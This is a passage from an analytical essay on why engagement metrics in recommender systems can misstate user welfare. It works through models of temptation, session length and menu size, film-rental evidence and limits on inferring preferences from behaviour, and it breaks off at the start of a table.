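Content with higher span and lower value can harm a user who has no impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would be enough. Suppose a lesson is worth 5 to the user and a platform can spread it over more videos by raising q. She wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average and each is worth 5(1 − q), so the total value stays at 5. Each video takes time she values at 1, so her utility is 4 if the lesson is a single video, 3 if it takes two on average and 0 if it takes five. A platform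 that maximizes engagement chooses five, which is the worst version she will accept.

She never acts against her own judgement. Every video she watches is worth at least as much to her as what she would otherwise be doing, and with p at 0 she leaves as soon as she has had enough. The platform's inference fails because she can only choose between staying and leaving, not between the short lesson and the long one, so her behaviour can't show that she would prefer the short one. Even the stronger claim therefore does not require a divided self.

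Microsoft's engineers saw a similar effect when a bug in an experiment caused its search engine, Bing, to show very poor results (Kohavi et al., 2012). Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. The obvious explanation, which doesn't involve temptation, is that people had to search again when they didn't find what they wanted, and that some clicked on advertisements instead. The engineers would have kept the bug if they had judged it by these two measures alone.

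Platforms may also choose this combination deliberately. In the model in *Addictive Platforms*, a paper on competition for attention, making a service more addictive lowers the benefit consumers get from joining but raises the benefit of each additional bit of attention they give it, so those who join have more reason to stay. When attention is scarce, more competition can make services worse, because each platform raises addictiveness to take attention from its rivals. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out this pressure by assuming a well-intentioned platform, so the two models describe separate causes whose effects could add up.

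Engagement can also mislead because it records whether a user picked something but not how much she gained. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, RecSys, October 2024) studies users who return repeatedly. On each visit, the platform recommends a set of items, and the user takes the best of them or her outside option. A majority of users prefer popular items and a minority prefer niche ones. The platform doesn't know at first which group a user belongs to, but it can learn from her choices. Even though the users are consistent, optimizing for engagement can cause large losses of utility, because the platform can maximize engagement by recommending popular items to everyone.

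In an invented example, 80 percent of users belong to a majority and the rest to a minority. Compared with the outside option, a popular item is worth 2 more to the majority and 1 more to the minority, while a niche item is worth 2 less to the majority and 6 more to the minority. These are averages, and the worth of each option varies randomly from day to day. In the standard logit model of choice, a user takes one of the recommended items with probability X/(1 + X), where X is the sum of e^v over those items and v is each item's average worth relative to the outside option. Her average gain from having the recommendations is log(1 + X). The table gives the results when the platform shows two items at a time.

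| What the platform shows | Share of occasions on which users pick an item | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Two popular items to everyone | 91.8% | 2.58 |
| One popular and one niche item to everyone | 90.6% | 2.92 |
| Two items of the kind each user prefers | 94.9% | 3.55 |

A platform that maximizes only today's engagement shows everyone two popular items. Showing one popular and one niche item instead lowers engagement by about one percentage point and raises utility by 13 percent. Engagement hardly reflects the improvement because most of the minority who prefer niche items were already picking something. A user who gets a niche item she loves instead of settling for a popular one still counts as one pick.

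Besbes and colleagues propose a similar policy, which starts with a mix of popular and niche items and learns what people like from their choices. The more weight the platform gives to the future, the closer this policy comes to both the best achievable utility and the best achievable engagement. In the invented example, a platform that had learned each user's type could move from the second row of the table to the third, where both figures are higher than in the first. The platform gives up only a little engagement during the early learning period because it shows several items at once.

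This remedy needs no surveys, since consistent users reveal which item they prefer when they see both. It would fix the split lesson only if the platform also offered the short version, and it would not fix Example 2, because what keeps that user watching is not what she values.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports experimental evidence from Netflix and presents a model in which better recommendations directly raise engagement. When the system has imprecise information about users, it recommends a popular title. As its information improves, it more often recommends the best title for each user, and some people who would have watched nothing watch something. The platform in this model gets better information without using recommendations to acquire it, so it doesn't face the early sacrifice that Besbes and colleagues describe.

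Higher engagement in the Netflix model does not necessarily benefit everyone, however. A recommendation adds a bonus to a title's appeal, and the proof that engagement rises relies on users who watch only because of that bonus, since even their best title is worth slightly less to them than what they would otherwise do. If the bonus represents a real benefit, such as time saved in searching, these users are better off. If it is only a push to watch, they are slightly worse off.

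## Choosing from a menu when some items tempt

On services such as Netflix and YouTube, people choose from several titles on the screen, and how tempting a title is may have little to do with its value to them. Anwar and colleagues model which item the user picks, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues mostly model how long she stays. The choice model suits films and longer videos, but posts on X or Instagram take almost no time to consume, so users almost certainly consume whatever is recommended and have little to choose.

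### The choice score

Each item has two values for each user. Its enrichment, u, is whatever she genuinely wants from it, which could be a long-term benefit or simply what she says she prefers. Its temptation, v, is her immediate desire to pick it, whatever its enrichment. She picks the option with the highest choice score,

λu + (1 − λ)v,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of enrichment in her choices. If λ is 1, she always picks what is best for her and revealed preference holds. If λ is 0.5, she ranks options by u + v, like Gul and Pesendorfer's diner, but resisting costs her nothing, because an item has no effect on her unless she picks it.

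The recommended items always compete with an outside option, such as another app, a book or an early night. In each round, one of the user's outside options is drawn at random. This option has its own enrichment and temptation, and she scores it the same way as the recommended items. Unlike W in the model of sessions, it can tempt her, so she may leave the platform for something worse.

She also has no reflective self to keep her away when a visit isn't worthwhile. She makes every decision by the same score, including whether to use the platform, so using it can leave her worse off on average.

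### When clicks rank items backwards

Suppose item Y is more enriching than item X. The user still picks X if its lead in temptation is more than λ/(1 − λ) times Y's lead in enrichment. When λ is 0.25, this ratio is one third, so the user picks an item that is 3 units less enriching if it is more tempting by over 1 unit. Anwar and colleagues use 0.25 as the typical value in their simulations, but they chose it to make the effect of temptation easy to see and did not estimate it from data.

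The same ratio determines when a user's choices rank a whole catalogue backwards. The paper doesn't derive this condition, but it follows from the choice score with a little algebra. Suppose temptation falls in a straight line as enrichment rises, so that v = a − ku for some positive k. The choice score is then

(1 − λ)a + [λ − (1 − λ)k]u.

The first term is the same for every item, so the sign of the square bracket determines the order in which the user ranks them. If it is positive, she ranks them from most to least enriching. If it is negative, which happens when k is greater than λ/(1 − λ), she ranks them in the opposite order. The table shows three invented films for a user with λ = 0.25 and a = 10.

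| Enrichment | Temptation if k = 0.2 | Choice score | Temptation if k = 0.5 | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.6 | 7.70 | 9.0 | 7.25 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 8.00 | 7.5 | 6.88 |
| 8 | 8.4 | 8.30 | 6.0 | 6.50 |

With k at 0.2, she still picks the best film, even though temptation has three times the weight of enrichment in her choices and the worse films are more tempting. A platform that ranked films by predicted clicks would rank them correctly. With k at 0.5, it would put the worst film first. Revealed preference therefore fails only if temptation rises steeply enough as enrichment falls. The threshold for k rises with λ, the weight a user gives to enrichment, and is 1 if λ is 0.5 and 3 if λ is 0.75.

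Real items would scatter around any such line. If k is the slope of the best-fitting line, the threshold still determines whether enrichment and choice score tend to rise together or move in opposite directions across the catalogue, though individual pairs of items can depart from that trend.

### What film rentals show about temptation

*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009), which Anwar and colleagues cite, provides the best field evidence that temptation affects which item people pick. It covers 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian DVD service, who rented 101,545 films between March and June 2006. All were on a plan that let them keep three films at home for as long as they liked without late fees. Each customer kept an ordered list of films she wanted, and when she returned one, Quickflix mailed her the next available film on the list. She therefore chose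 what to rent days or weeks ahead but chose what to watch on the night.

Milkman and colleagues measured how much people felt they should watch each film, relative to how much they wanted to. They paid 145 American volunteers to rate films on both scales from 1 to 7, and subtracted the "want" score from the "should" score. Of the rated films, 500 were also in Quickflix's catalogue. The researchers regressed these films' scores on genre, age rating, release date and other features, which explained 44 percent of the variation, and used the regression to score all 17,258 films in the catalogue. An Australian wartime documentary, *Kokoda Frontline*, was at the "should" end, and a violent science-fiction horror film, *The Story of Ricky*, was at the "want" end.

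Customers kept "should" films longer. The same customer would typically keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half (17 percent) longer than the action film *Alien vs. Predator*. To test whether people changed their minds about the order, the researchers examined 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented consecutively, where the second arrived before the first was returned. Customers returned the second film first in 13.3 percent of pairs when the first was more of a "should" film than the second, and in 11.3 percent when it was more of a "want" film. After allowing for film length and differences between customers, the gap was 1.3 percentage points.

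The gap is small, and customers returned most pairs in the order they had ranked them. It probably understates the effect, because some customers had already watched the first film when the second arrived and so could not reverse the order. Customers had also chosen every film themselves, in advance. A platform that shows whatever draws the most clicks tempts people more than their own lists do.

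Temptation is one possible explanation, but people might also keep serious films longer because they like them more, or because it is useful to have one in the house for the right mood. Milkman and colleagues found that "should" films were, if anything, less popular, and that the extra time customers kept them shrank as they gained experience with the service, which is hard to explain if keeping them was sensible. They also surveyed 121 people who had rented a "should" film first and returned it second. Of these, 64.5 percent said the "want" film had been more appealing when the time came, 31.4 percent said they had been saving the "should" film for the right mood, and 4.1 percent said they had liked it so much that they kept it longer. Self-reports are weak evidence, and nearly a third of the answers fit the sensible explanation, so the study makes temptation the most likely cause but does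 not rule out the others.

The ratings also allow a rough estimate of how steep the trade-off is. Across the 500 films, the "want" and "should" scores had a correlation of −0.22. If they stand in for temptation and enrichment and vary by similar amounts, k is about 0.22, and choices would tend to run against enrichment only for users with λ below about 0.18. Each film had fewer than nine raters on average, and random error in ratings tends to weaken a correlation. But the definitions given to raters implied that extreme "should" films are mostly not extreme "want" films, which may have created some of the negative correlation. The volunteers also rated films for people in general, whereas enrichment and temptation in the model are personal. Still, the estimate suggests that an exact reversal across an ordinary film catalogue would require a user who is very strongly swayed by temptation.

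### One more item, and only worthy items

A catalogue that is safe on average can still contain one item that does great harm. Anwar and colleagues point out that adding a single item can make a user arbitrarily worse off if temptation affects her choices. In standard models, an extra recommendation can't hurt her, apart from the moment it takes to look at it, because she can ignore it. Suppose λ is 0.25 and the best item on the screen for her is a film with u = 8 and v = 4, which has a choice score of 5 and beats her outside option. If the platform adds an item with u = −10 and v = 11, its score is 5.75, so she picks it and her enrichment falls from 8 to −10. An item with u = −100 and v = 41 has the same score, but choosing it would lower her enrichment to −100.

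The loss is unbounded only if temptation is unbounded. If no item's temptation could exceed 11, the user would never choose an item with enrichment below −13 over the film. Even with that limit, the user would be at risk whenever the platform added an item without knowing how it compared with the others.

Showing varied items to learn what people like does little harm to consistent users, but it is therefore riskier when some items tempt. A larger and more varied set is more likely to include an item that the user chooses over a better one. The platform learns which item has the highest choice score, but the user is left worse off.

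If a system recommends only the most enriching items, the user may not pick them. One of the paper's authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, as their first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. They finally watched it on a 15-hour flight.

The model explains both outcomes. If the epic has enrichment u = 10 and temptation v = 0, its choice score is 2.5 when λ is 0.25. At home, an evening of television with u = 2 and v = 5 scores 4.25, so the viewer watches television and gets an enrichment of 2. A lighter film with u = 6 and v = 4 scores 4.5, so the viewer would choose it over television and get 6. On the plane, if the alternative is staring at the seat in front, with u = 1 and v = 2, the viewer watches the epic and gets 10. Recommending the lighter film there as well would be a mistake, because the viewer would choose it over the epic and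 get only 6.

A platform that wants to help its users therefore has to consider how much enrichment they consume, which can differ greatly from how much it recommends. Anwar and colleagues note that Luis von Ahn, who created the language-learning app Duolingo, acknowledges a trade-off between how much the app teaches and how well it keeps its users, who have other apps on their phones.

### The best recommendation, one round at a time

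Anwar and colleagues set the platform the goal of maximizing the total enrichment the user consumes, on and off the platform, over a fixed number of rounds. In each round she picks one option, and an item she has consumed doesn't return. The best strategy is "locally greedy" (Theorem 1), meaning that in each round the platform recommends the item that gives the highest expected enrichment when the user chooses between that item and whatever outside option she has. The platform doesn't need to plan ahead, even though what it recommends now affects what it will have left to recommend later.

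An item's expected enrichment in this sense depends on how likely she is to pick it as well as on what it is worth. If the enrichment of her outside options is unrelated to their choice scores, it equals

ū + P × (u − ū),

where ū is the average enrichment of her outside options and P is the probability that she picks the item over them. The platform should therefore recommend the item with the highest product of P and u − ū. An epic that she never picks adds nothing, and neither does an irresistible video that is worth no more than what she would otherwise be doing.

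To turn the theorem into an algorithm, Anwar and colleagues assume that outside options' enrichment and choice scores are unrelated. This is more restrictive than it looks, because the choice score includes λu. A more enriching outside option can have the same average score only if it is less tempting, by λ/(1 − λ) for each unit of enrichment, which is exactly the threshold at which choices begin to reverse the order of value. The theorem doesn't need this assumption.

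The proof starts from the fact that the user always picks the option with the highest score, so recommending a set of items has the same effect as recommending only its highest-scoring item. Any strategy is then a sequence of single recommendations that branches according to whether she picked the last one. With one round left, the greedy choice is best by definition. Assume that greedy recommendation is best for some number of rounds, and consider a strategy with one more. After the first round, greedy recommendation is best by assumption, so only the first item needs checking. If a greedy platform would have reached that item later anyway, moving it back to its usual place changes the order of her picks but not their total value or probability. If a greedy platform would never have reached it, replacing it with the next item in the greedy order gives her at least as much value. Starting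 with an item other than the greedy choice therefore never helps.

The argument depends on the model's assumption that the user loses nothing by postponing an item. An item she passes over is just as enriching and tempting in the next round, and watching one item doesn't change the value of another. The theorem would fail if a good introductory documentary made a harder one more rewarding, or if a run of cat videos left the user with less patience. Experienced Quickflix customers put off "should" films less, which suggests that people's choices do change with practice. The theorem also treats every round alike, so a four-hour film and a three-minute clip each take up one round.

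The largest assumption is that the platform knows the enrichment and temptation of every item and every outside option, how often each outside option arises, and each user's λ. The only thing it may not know is which outside option a user has at the moment. The theorem therefore describes the best a platform could do, and Anwar and colleagues propose approximating this by estimating the missing quantities from ratings and choices.

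### The gambler and the student

Two of their examples show how much the outside option matters. One user would otherwise be gambling online, and another should be revising for an exam. The platform can recommend an informational video about large language models, an episode of the popular science show *MythBusters*, or a cat video. The table uses invented numbers for these cases, with λ = 0.25. Gambling has u = −10 and a choice score of 5, and revision has u = 9 and a choice score of 3.75.

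| Recommended item | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | The gambler gets | The student gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video about language models | 6 | 2 | 3.00 | −10 (gambles) | 9 (revises) |
| *MythBusters* | 4 | 7 | 6.25 | 4 | 4 |
| Cat video | 1 | 10 | 7.75 | 1 | 1 |

For the gambler, the best recommendation is *MythBusters*, the most enriching item that can compete with gambling. Even the cat video is much better for her than a worthy video that she ignores, so a platform that maximized clicks would do her some good. For the student, the best recommendation is the dull video, because it sends her back to her books. An empty screen would work equally well. The platform helps her most when she leaves, which would appear as a failure in its engagement data.

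If the platform doesn't know which of the two situations a user is in, it can apply the greedy rule to the probabilities. The dull video gives her 9 if she would otherwise revise and −10 if she would otherwise gamble, while *MythBusters* gives her 4 either way. *MythBusters* is the better recommendation if the chance that she would gamble is above 5/19, or about 26 percent. The platform can't learn that chance from clicks alone, because both users would click on *MythBusters* rather than take their outside options.

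Platforms tend to treat anything else people might do as competition. Anwar and colleagues cite a remark by Reed Hastings, then chief executive of Netflix, that the company competes with everything people do to relax, including sleep. In the model, sleep is an outside option with high enrichment but perhaps too little temptation for people to choose it over another episode late at night.

### How many options to show

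A platform with perfect information would never need to show more than one item, but real platforms show several because they don't know which one the user will value most that day. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to this case and ask how many options a platform should show after each item. YouTube shows a menu like this when autoplay is off.

Having to choose interrupts the impulsive self, so finishing one item no longer draws the user into the next. However, the platform must show a preview of each option, such as a thumbnail or headline, and any preview may tempt the impulsive self. The user looks through the options in random order and immediately picks the first one that tempts her. If none does, her reflective self sees what each option is worth and either picks the best one or leaves.

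If each preview appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, the chance that at least one of d options does is

1 − (1 − p)^d.

With p at 0.1, the chance that at least one item tempts the impulsive self is 10 percent for one option, 41 percent for five and 65 percent for ten. With more options, the best item available to the reflective self improves, but that self gets to choose less often. When the impulsive self chooses, the user gets an item of only average value, and she can't leave until she reaches a menu with nothing that tempts that self.

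Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the reflective self is in control and still wants more, it stays if the best option is worth at least some threshold and leaves otherwise. Their theorem also gives formulas for the user's expected utility and session length. With p = 0.1, q = 0.5 and W = 1, the table applies these formulas to items worth 1 or 4 to her with equal probability, the values Kleinberg and colleagues use in their illustration.

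| Options shown | Chance that one appeals to the impulsive self | Expected session (items) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 41% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 65% | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 14 | 77% | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 79% | stays away | 0 |

Three options are best for this user. Going from one to three makes it more likely that she sees an item worth 4, which outweighs the greater risk that the impulsive self takes over. A fourth option would lower her utility, but her sessions keep getting longer up to the fourteenth. A platform that tested different numbers of options and kept the one with the longest sessions would show her 14, and she would gain almost nothing from visiting. The same thing happened when the platform could vary moreishness directly, although here the items themselves stay the same.

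Kleinberg and colleagues find that, across a range of values for p and q, engagement usually peaks at a larger menu size than utility does. Both menu sizes fall as previews become more tempting and rise with span, since a user who wants a longer session gains more from having good items to choose from.

Maximising engagement doesn't always mean offering too many options, because the risk of getting stuck also makes the reflective self more selective. In a counterexample by Kleinberg and colleagues, the user wants exactly one item, items are worth 1.011 or 1.05 with equal probability, p is 0.01 and W is 1. If the platform shows one option at a time, she gives up 1.0101 on average by picking an item, counting the chance that she watches more afterwards. Both kinds of item are worth more than that, so she always watches. With two options the average rises to 1.0203, so an item worth 1.011 no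 longer justifies the risk. She leaves at once unless she sees an item worth 1.05, which happens three times out of four.

By their formulas, adding a second option raises her expected utility from 0.0204 to 0.0220 but lowers the number of items she watches from 1.01 to 0.77. A third option would lower her utility again. A platform that compared one option with two by engagement would see consumption drop by about a quarter and go back to one, even though she was better off with two.

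## Why engagement data alone cannot reveal which case holds

A platform that knew the moreishness, span and value of its content could avoid all of these mistakes. It doesn't observe these properties, and in the basic session model it can't infer them from session data, however many sessions it records.

### Two feeds with identical sessions

The reason lies in how the two selves add up to a session. Count the items a user sees up to and including the one that satisfies her reflective self, and call that number A. Then, starting again from that same item, count up to and including the first one that doesn't appeal to her impulsive self, and call that number B. She leaves at that point. The item that satisfied her is in both counts, so the session length is

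T = A + B − 1.

A and B are geometric waiting times: A equals n with probability (1 − q)q^(n−1), and B equals n with probability (1 − p)p^(n−1). Kleinberg and colleagues write session length this way in the proof of a theorem about surveys. The derivation below uses their published model, but they do not state its result.

If p and q trade places, A and B trade distributions, and their sum stays the same. The chance of a session of exactly t items, when p and q differ, is

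(1 − p)(1 − q)(q^t − p^t)/(q − p),

which has the same value whichever number is p and whichever is q. Neither v̄ nor W appears in it.

Two hypothetical feeds both have v̄ = 3 and W = 1. The "chips" feed has p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, and the "salad" feed has p = 0.5 and q = 0.75.

| | Chips feed | Salad feed |
|---|---|---|
| Items she wants, on average | 2 | 4 |
| Overrun, on average | 3 | 1 |
| Average session | 5 | 5 |
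| Sessions of one item | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Sessions of more than ten items | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Expected utility | 1 | 7 |

Every other statistic of session length is also the same for both feeds, so session lengths cannot show that the user of the salad feed gains seven times as much.

Even if the platform knew which feed was which, it could not calculate utility without v̄. The chips feed gives a utility of 2v̄ − 5, which is 0 if v̄ is 2.5 and 15 if v̄ is 10, though the sessions are the same in both cases. The salad feed with v̄ = 1.5 gives a utility of 1, the same as the chips feed with v̄ = 3.

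The exact swap depends on the assumption that the reflective self is equally likely to have had enough after every item. In the version of the model where interest fades at a steady rate γ, the user always sees at least t* + 1 items and then leaves after each item with probability 1 − p. A platform could read t* off its shortest sessions and p off the rate at which longer ones die out. It would then know how moreish its content was, but only because the model fixes how interest fades, and it still couldn't work out her utility. Three users with p = 0.5 and t* = 4 have identical sessions, averaging 6 items:

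| Value of the first item, v̄ | Rate of fading, γ | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 52.8 |

### What A/B tests add

An A/B test establishes that a new feed caused longer sessions, but not whether it made users better off. Suppose the original feed has p and q both at 0.5, which gives the user a utility of 3, and a new feed lengthens the average session from 3 items to 5. The user's utility falls to 1 if the new feed is the chips feed and rises to 7 if it is the salad feed, but the test would produce the same records in both cases.

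A larger test would only make the estimate of session length more precise. With 10,000 sessions on the new feed, the platform would know the average length to within about 0.07 of an item, and with a million, to within about 0.007. It could be almost certain that the two numbers behind the sessions were 0.5 and 0.75, but it would still have no evidence about which number belonged to which self.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities agreed on at a workshop about experiments. It estimates that a platform with over 10 million monthly users runs between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, typically for three days to three months each. Longer tests usually lead to the same decision. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after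 two months 95 percent of the time. This reassures a company whose goal is long-run engagement, but the decision at two months is also based on engagement. The experts did identify changes to content quality as a case where short-run and long-run effects more often point in opposite directions. A test long enough to detect this partly measures whether people come back, which is different from how long they stay.

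*Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) describes a new model for predicting how long people will watch each video. In a test of the model, engineers saw sessions rise from 28.52 videos to 31.16, which they count as an improvement. At v̄ = 3 and W = 1, the extra 2.64 videos would raise the user's welfare by about 5.3 if higher span produced them, and lower it by about 2.6 if moreishness did.

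The other measures complicate both readings. Total viewing time hardly changed despite the extra videos, so the pessimistic figure is probably too harsh. Viewers abandoned fewer videos within three seconds, disliked fewer and shared more, while likes barely moved. The engineers conclude that people were having more meaningful viewing events per session. They may be right, but their conclusion depends on an assumption about which self decides to keep watching past the third second and which self decides to share.

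Engineers who test chatbots have the same difficulty. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) measures engagement by whether a user returns within six hours, but notes that she may return because the assistant helped her or because it didn't. The engineers therefore use the measure to choose which versions to test properly, not to measure welfare or justify a launch.

A platform could at least learn whether two feeds are of the same kind by experimenting with its mix of content. Suppose both feeds average 5 items with the pattern in the table above, and the platform doesn't know whether either is chips or salad. It can show some users an even blend of the two. If the feeds are of the same kind, sessions still average 5 items. If they are of opposite kinds, the blend has an average p and an average q of 0.625, and the model gives sessions of about 4.4 items. A few thousand sessions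 would be enough to detect the difference.

By repeating this, the platform could sort its feeds into two groups, one all chips and the other all salad, but it could not tell which was which, because swapping p and q for every item in the catalogue leaves the session length of every possible blend unchanged. This holds even when moreishness and span are related across sources, in which case the averages alone give the wrong session length. A single reliable fact from outside the engagement data, such as whether one particular feed is chips or salad, would identify both groups.

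### Users who differ from one another

These calculations assume that every user responds to a feed in the same way. If users differ, session lengths reveal even less.

Suppose a platform finds that its session lengths follow a single geometric distribution with an average of 4 items. The model predicts this if no user has an active impulsive self and q is 0.75. In that case, with v̄ = 3 and W = 1, each visit is worth 8.

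Suppose instead that q is 0.5 for everyone. A third of the users have no impulsive self, and on average they see 2 items and gain 4. The other two-thirds have p = 0.75, and on average they see 5 items and gain 1. The pooled sessions have the same distribution as before, because the chance of a session of t items is one third of 0.75^t in both populations. The average utility in the mixed population is 2, a quarter of what the platform would infer. Two-thirds of the users spend, on average, more of the session in the overrun than in the part they want, but the pooled data match those of a platform with no overrun.

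A platform that keeps separate records for each user can undo part of this, because it would see that some people average 2 items and others 5. For the people who average 5, though, the swap would still leave it unable to tell whether they were eating chips or salad. Separate records also don't help if the difference is between occasions. If the same woman can put the phone down on only one evening in three, her own history is the misleading mixture.

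Comparing users introduces further errors. Participants at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe broadly agreed that people who are more active in the short run stay active in the long run partly because of characteristics the platform doesn't measure, such as how much free time they have. In the session model, free time would lower W. On the chips feed, a user whose alternatives are worth 0.5 per item gains 3.5 from a visit, while a user with an equally long session whose alternatives are worth 1 per item gains 1.

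### Predicting behaviour and inferring what lies behind it

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) argues that most machine learning on human behaviour has this structure. It describes a hypothetical "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. Its maker wants only for her to be happy with it in the long run. The pantry keeps her supplied with milk and finds new foods that she likes. But she has a weakness for Doritos, which she manages by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because the pantry has learned what she will eat rather than what she wants to have eaten, it replaces the small bags with large ones and then orders more of them.

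They call a task an inversion problem when its goal depends on a mental state that the behavioural data don't measure. "Inversion" here means working backwards from an effect to its cause. It doesn't mean that welfare falls as engagement rises, and an inversion problem can exist where the two rise together. They compare this to the problem facing a submarine commander who has only the times at which sonar echoes return. She can turn these into distances because physics supplies the speed of sound in water at a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Without the physics, more echoes wouldn't tell her the distances. Platforms have the behavioural data but lack a comparable model linking behaviour to mental states, and their designers may not notice because behaviour is so easy to interpret by intuition.

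The pantry is fictional, but Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues also describe an audit of Facebook in which Agan and her co-authors measured the gap. For both white and Black American users, the news feed ranked posts by friends of their own race above posts by friends of the other. When the researchers asked people which posts they wanted to see, they valued both groups of friends equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the same pattern, and in a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. This is evidence that an algorithm can learn preferences from quick reactions that people would reject on reflection. The audit concerns who appears in a feed, not how long people scroll, so it supports the general argument more than the session model.

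The most promising solution the paper discusses is to use the other behavior that platforms record besides session length. Clicking is probably more automatic than reading an article to the end or writing a comment, so content is suspect when its automatic and deliberate signals diverge. But even the most deliberate signal available may be partly automatic. To estimate what a fully reflective user would choose, the platform has to extend the trend from automatic to deliberate signals beyond anything it has observed, and only a psychological model, not the data, can determine whether the trend flattens or steepens there. Balancing many goals at once, such as clicks, comments and shares, doesn't solve this problem if the platform doesn't measure the goal it cares about.

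Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues think the inference can be useful without being perfect. Search engines improved a great deal once engineers used eye-tracking studies to correct for people's tendency to click on results near the top of the page, whether or not they are the best ones. Even allowing for two possible explanations of why the Doritos were eaten would improve the pantry.

### When the form of the weakness is unknown

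In the session model, the observer knows that the user has two selves, which one counts, and how they take turns. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to infer people's goals from their actions, have asked what observation can establish in more general settings.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study people who discount the future in a way that makes them change their minds, as Laibson's consumers do. In their example, someone at home wants to buy a gym membership and exercise, but once she is at the gym door and the effort is immediate, she would rather go home.

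If she foresees this, she won't buy the membership. Neither will someone who gets nothing out of exercise, so an observer who sees only that decision can't tell the two apart. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, even an observer with unlimited data and the right model of how such a person discounts cannot infer enough about her preferences to find the course of action that best satisfies them.

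In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that the observer knows the form of the weakness. They treat a person as a set of preferences and a decision rule, which turns those preferences into actions and contains all her biases. The observer knows what she would do in every situation and wants to separate her preferences from her decision rule.

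He can't, because any preferences whatever are consistent with her behaviour. The proof takes one line: combine the preferences with a decision rule that ignores them and always produces the actions she in fact takes. Three such explanations are especially simple:

- she has no preferences, and acts as she does anyway;
- she wants exactly what she does, and chooses perfectly;
- she wants the opposite of what she does, and chooses the worst option every time.

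When many theories fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. This excludes contrived accounts in which an elaborate rule happens to turn arbitrary preferences into the observed actions, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't exclude the three above. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour, and each of the three adds only a few lines to the description. A realistic account is probably longer because it has to state how strong each bias is and when it applies, though they argue for this step without proving it. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation was the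 shortest.

Simplicity also can't distinguish an explanation of someone's actions from its opposite. If a set of preferences and a decision rule explain the actions, so do the opposite preferences with the opposite rule, and the two explanations are about equally long. The chips and salad feeds are a small example of this, since each takes two numbers to describe.

Under the revealed-preference assumption, users do exactly what they want to do. A platform that looked for the simplest explanation of its users' behavior could therefore end up with the assumption it started from and mistake it for a finding.

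People nevertheless judge each other's preferences and weaknesses all the time, and often agree. The host's friends would probably know which guest wanted the chips taken away. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned these from observing behaviour alone. Cultures differ over some of these assumptions, and people can change their minds when a question is reworded, so there may not be one correct set. Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few modest assumptions, combined with enough data, would settle most of the rest.

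Their theorem is less discouraging for platforms than it first appears, because it allows for any decision rule, including absurd ones. The session model allows only a narrow family of rules, so far fewer interpretations fit the platform's data. But even within that family, the same data can fit both an interpretation in which a change helped the user and one in which it harmed them.

### What a remedy has to supply

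To tell the chips feed from the salad feed when their sessions match, a platform needs a signal that responds differently to the two selves. Candidates include the user's answer to a survey after the session, whether the user returns another day, and what the user does when a break interrupts the feed.

The platform also needs an assumption about how the signal depends on each self. Answering a survey, returning to the app and closing it are all behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them as much as to scrolling. A rating identifies the salad feed only if the reflective self gives the rating, or at least has more influence over it than over the next swipe. To calculate utility from a correct label, the platform must also make assumptions about v̄ and W, such as how many points on a rating scale correspond to an hour spent elsewhere. If the assumption about the signal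 is wrong, for example because people who have just been hooked tend to rate the session highly, the platform will assign the wrong labels, and more engagement data will not correct them.

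## Surveys and ratings as evidence of reflective judgement

Asking users is the most direct way to learn what their reflective selves think. Surveys produce far less data than engagement does, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to learn what kind of content a platform has, rather than optimizing for the answers. The simplest check is whether the changes that lengthened sessions also raised satisfaction. If they mostly lowered it, the platform should rely less on engagement. A more detailed check is to survey users after each session, assuming that their answers estimate, perhaps noisily, what the session was worth to the reflective self.

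### How satisfaction changes with session length

An average score of 4 out of 5 means little unless the platform knows what score users would give a worthless visit. Comparing the scores of short and long sessions on the same feed is more informative.

Suppose a session lasted t items. The user wanted some number of them, n, and the rest were overrun. If q is larger than p, a long session probably went on because she wanted more, so n is probably close to t. If p is larger, n is probably small. The chance that she wanted exactly n items is proportional to β^(n−1), where β is q/p. Averaging over the possible values of n gives

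N(t) = tβ^t/(β^t − 1) − 1/(β − 1),

or (t + 1)/2 if p and q are equal. The session was therefore worth v̄ × N(t) − W × t on average. The table applies this to the chips feed (p = 0.75, q = 0.5) and the salad feed, which swaps the two numbers, with v̄ = 3 and W = 1.

| Session length | Share of sessions on either feed | Items wanted, chips | Utility, chips | Items wanted, salad | Utility, salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
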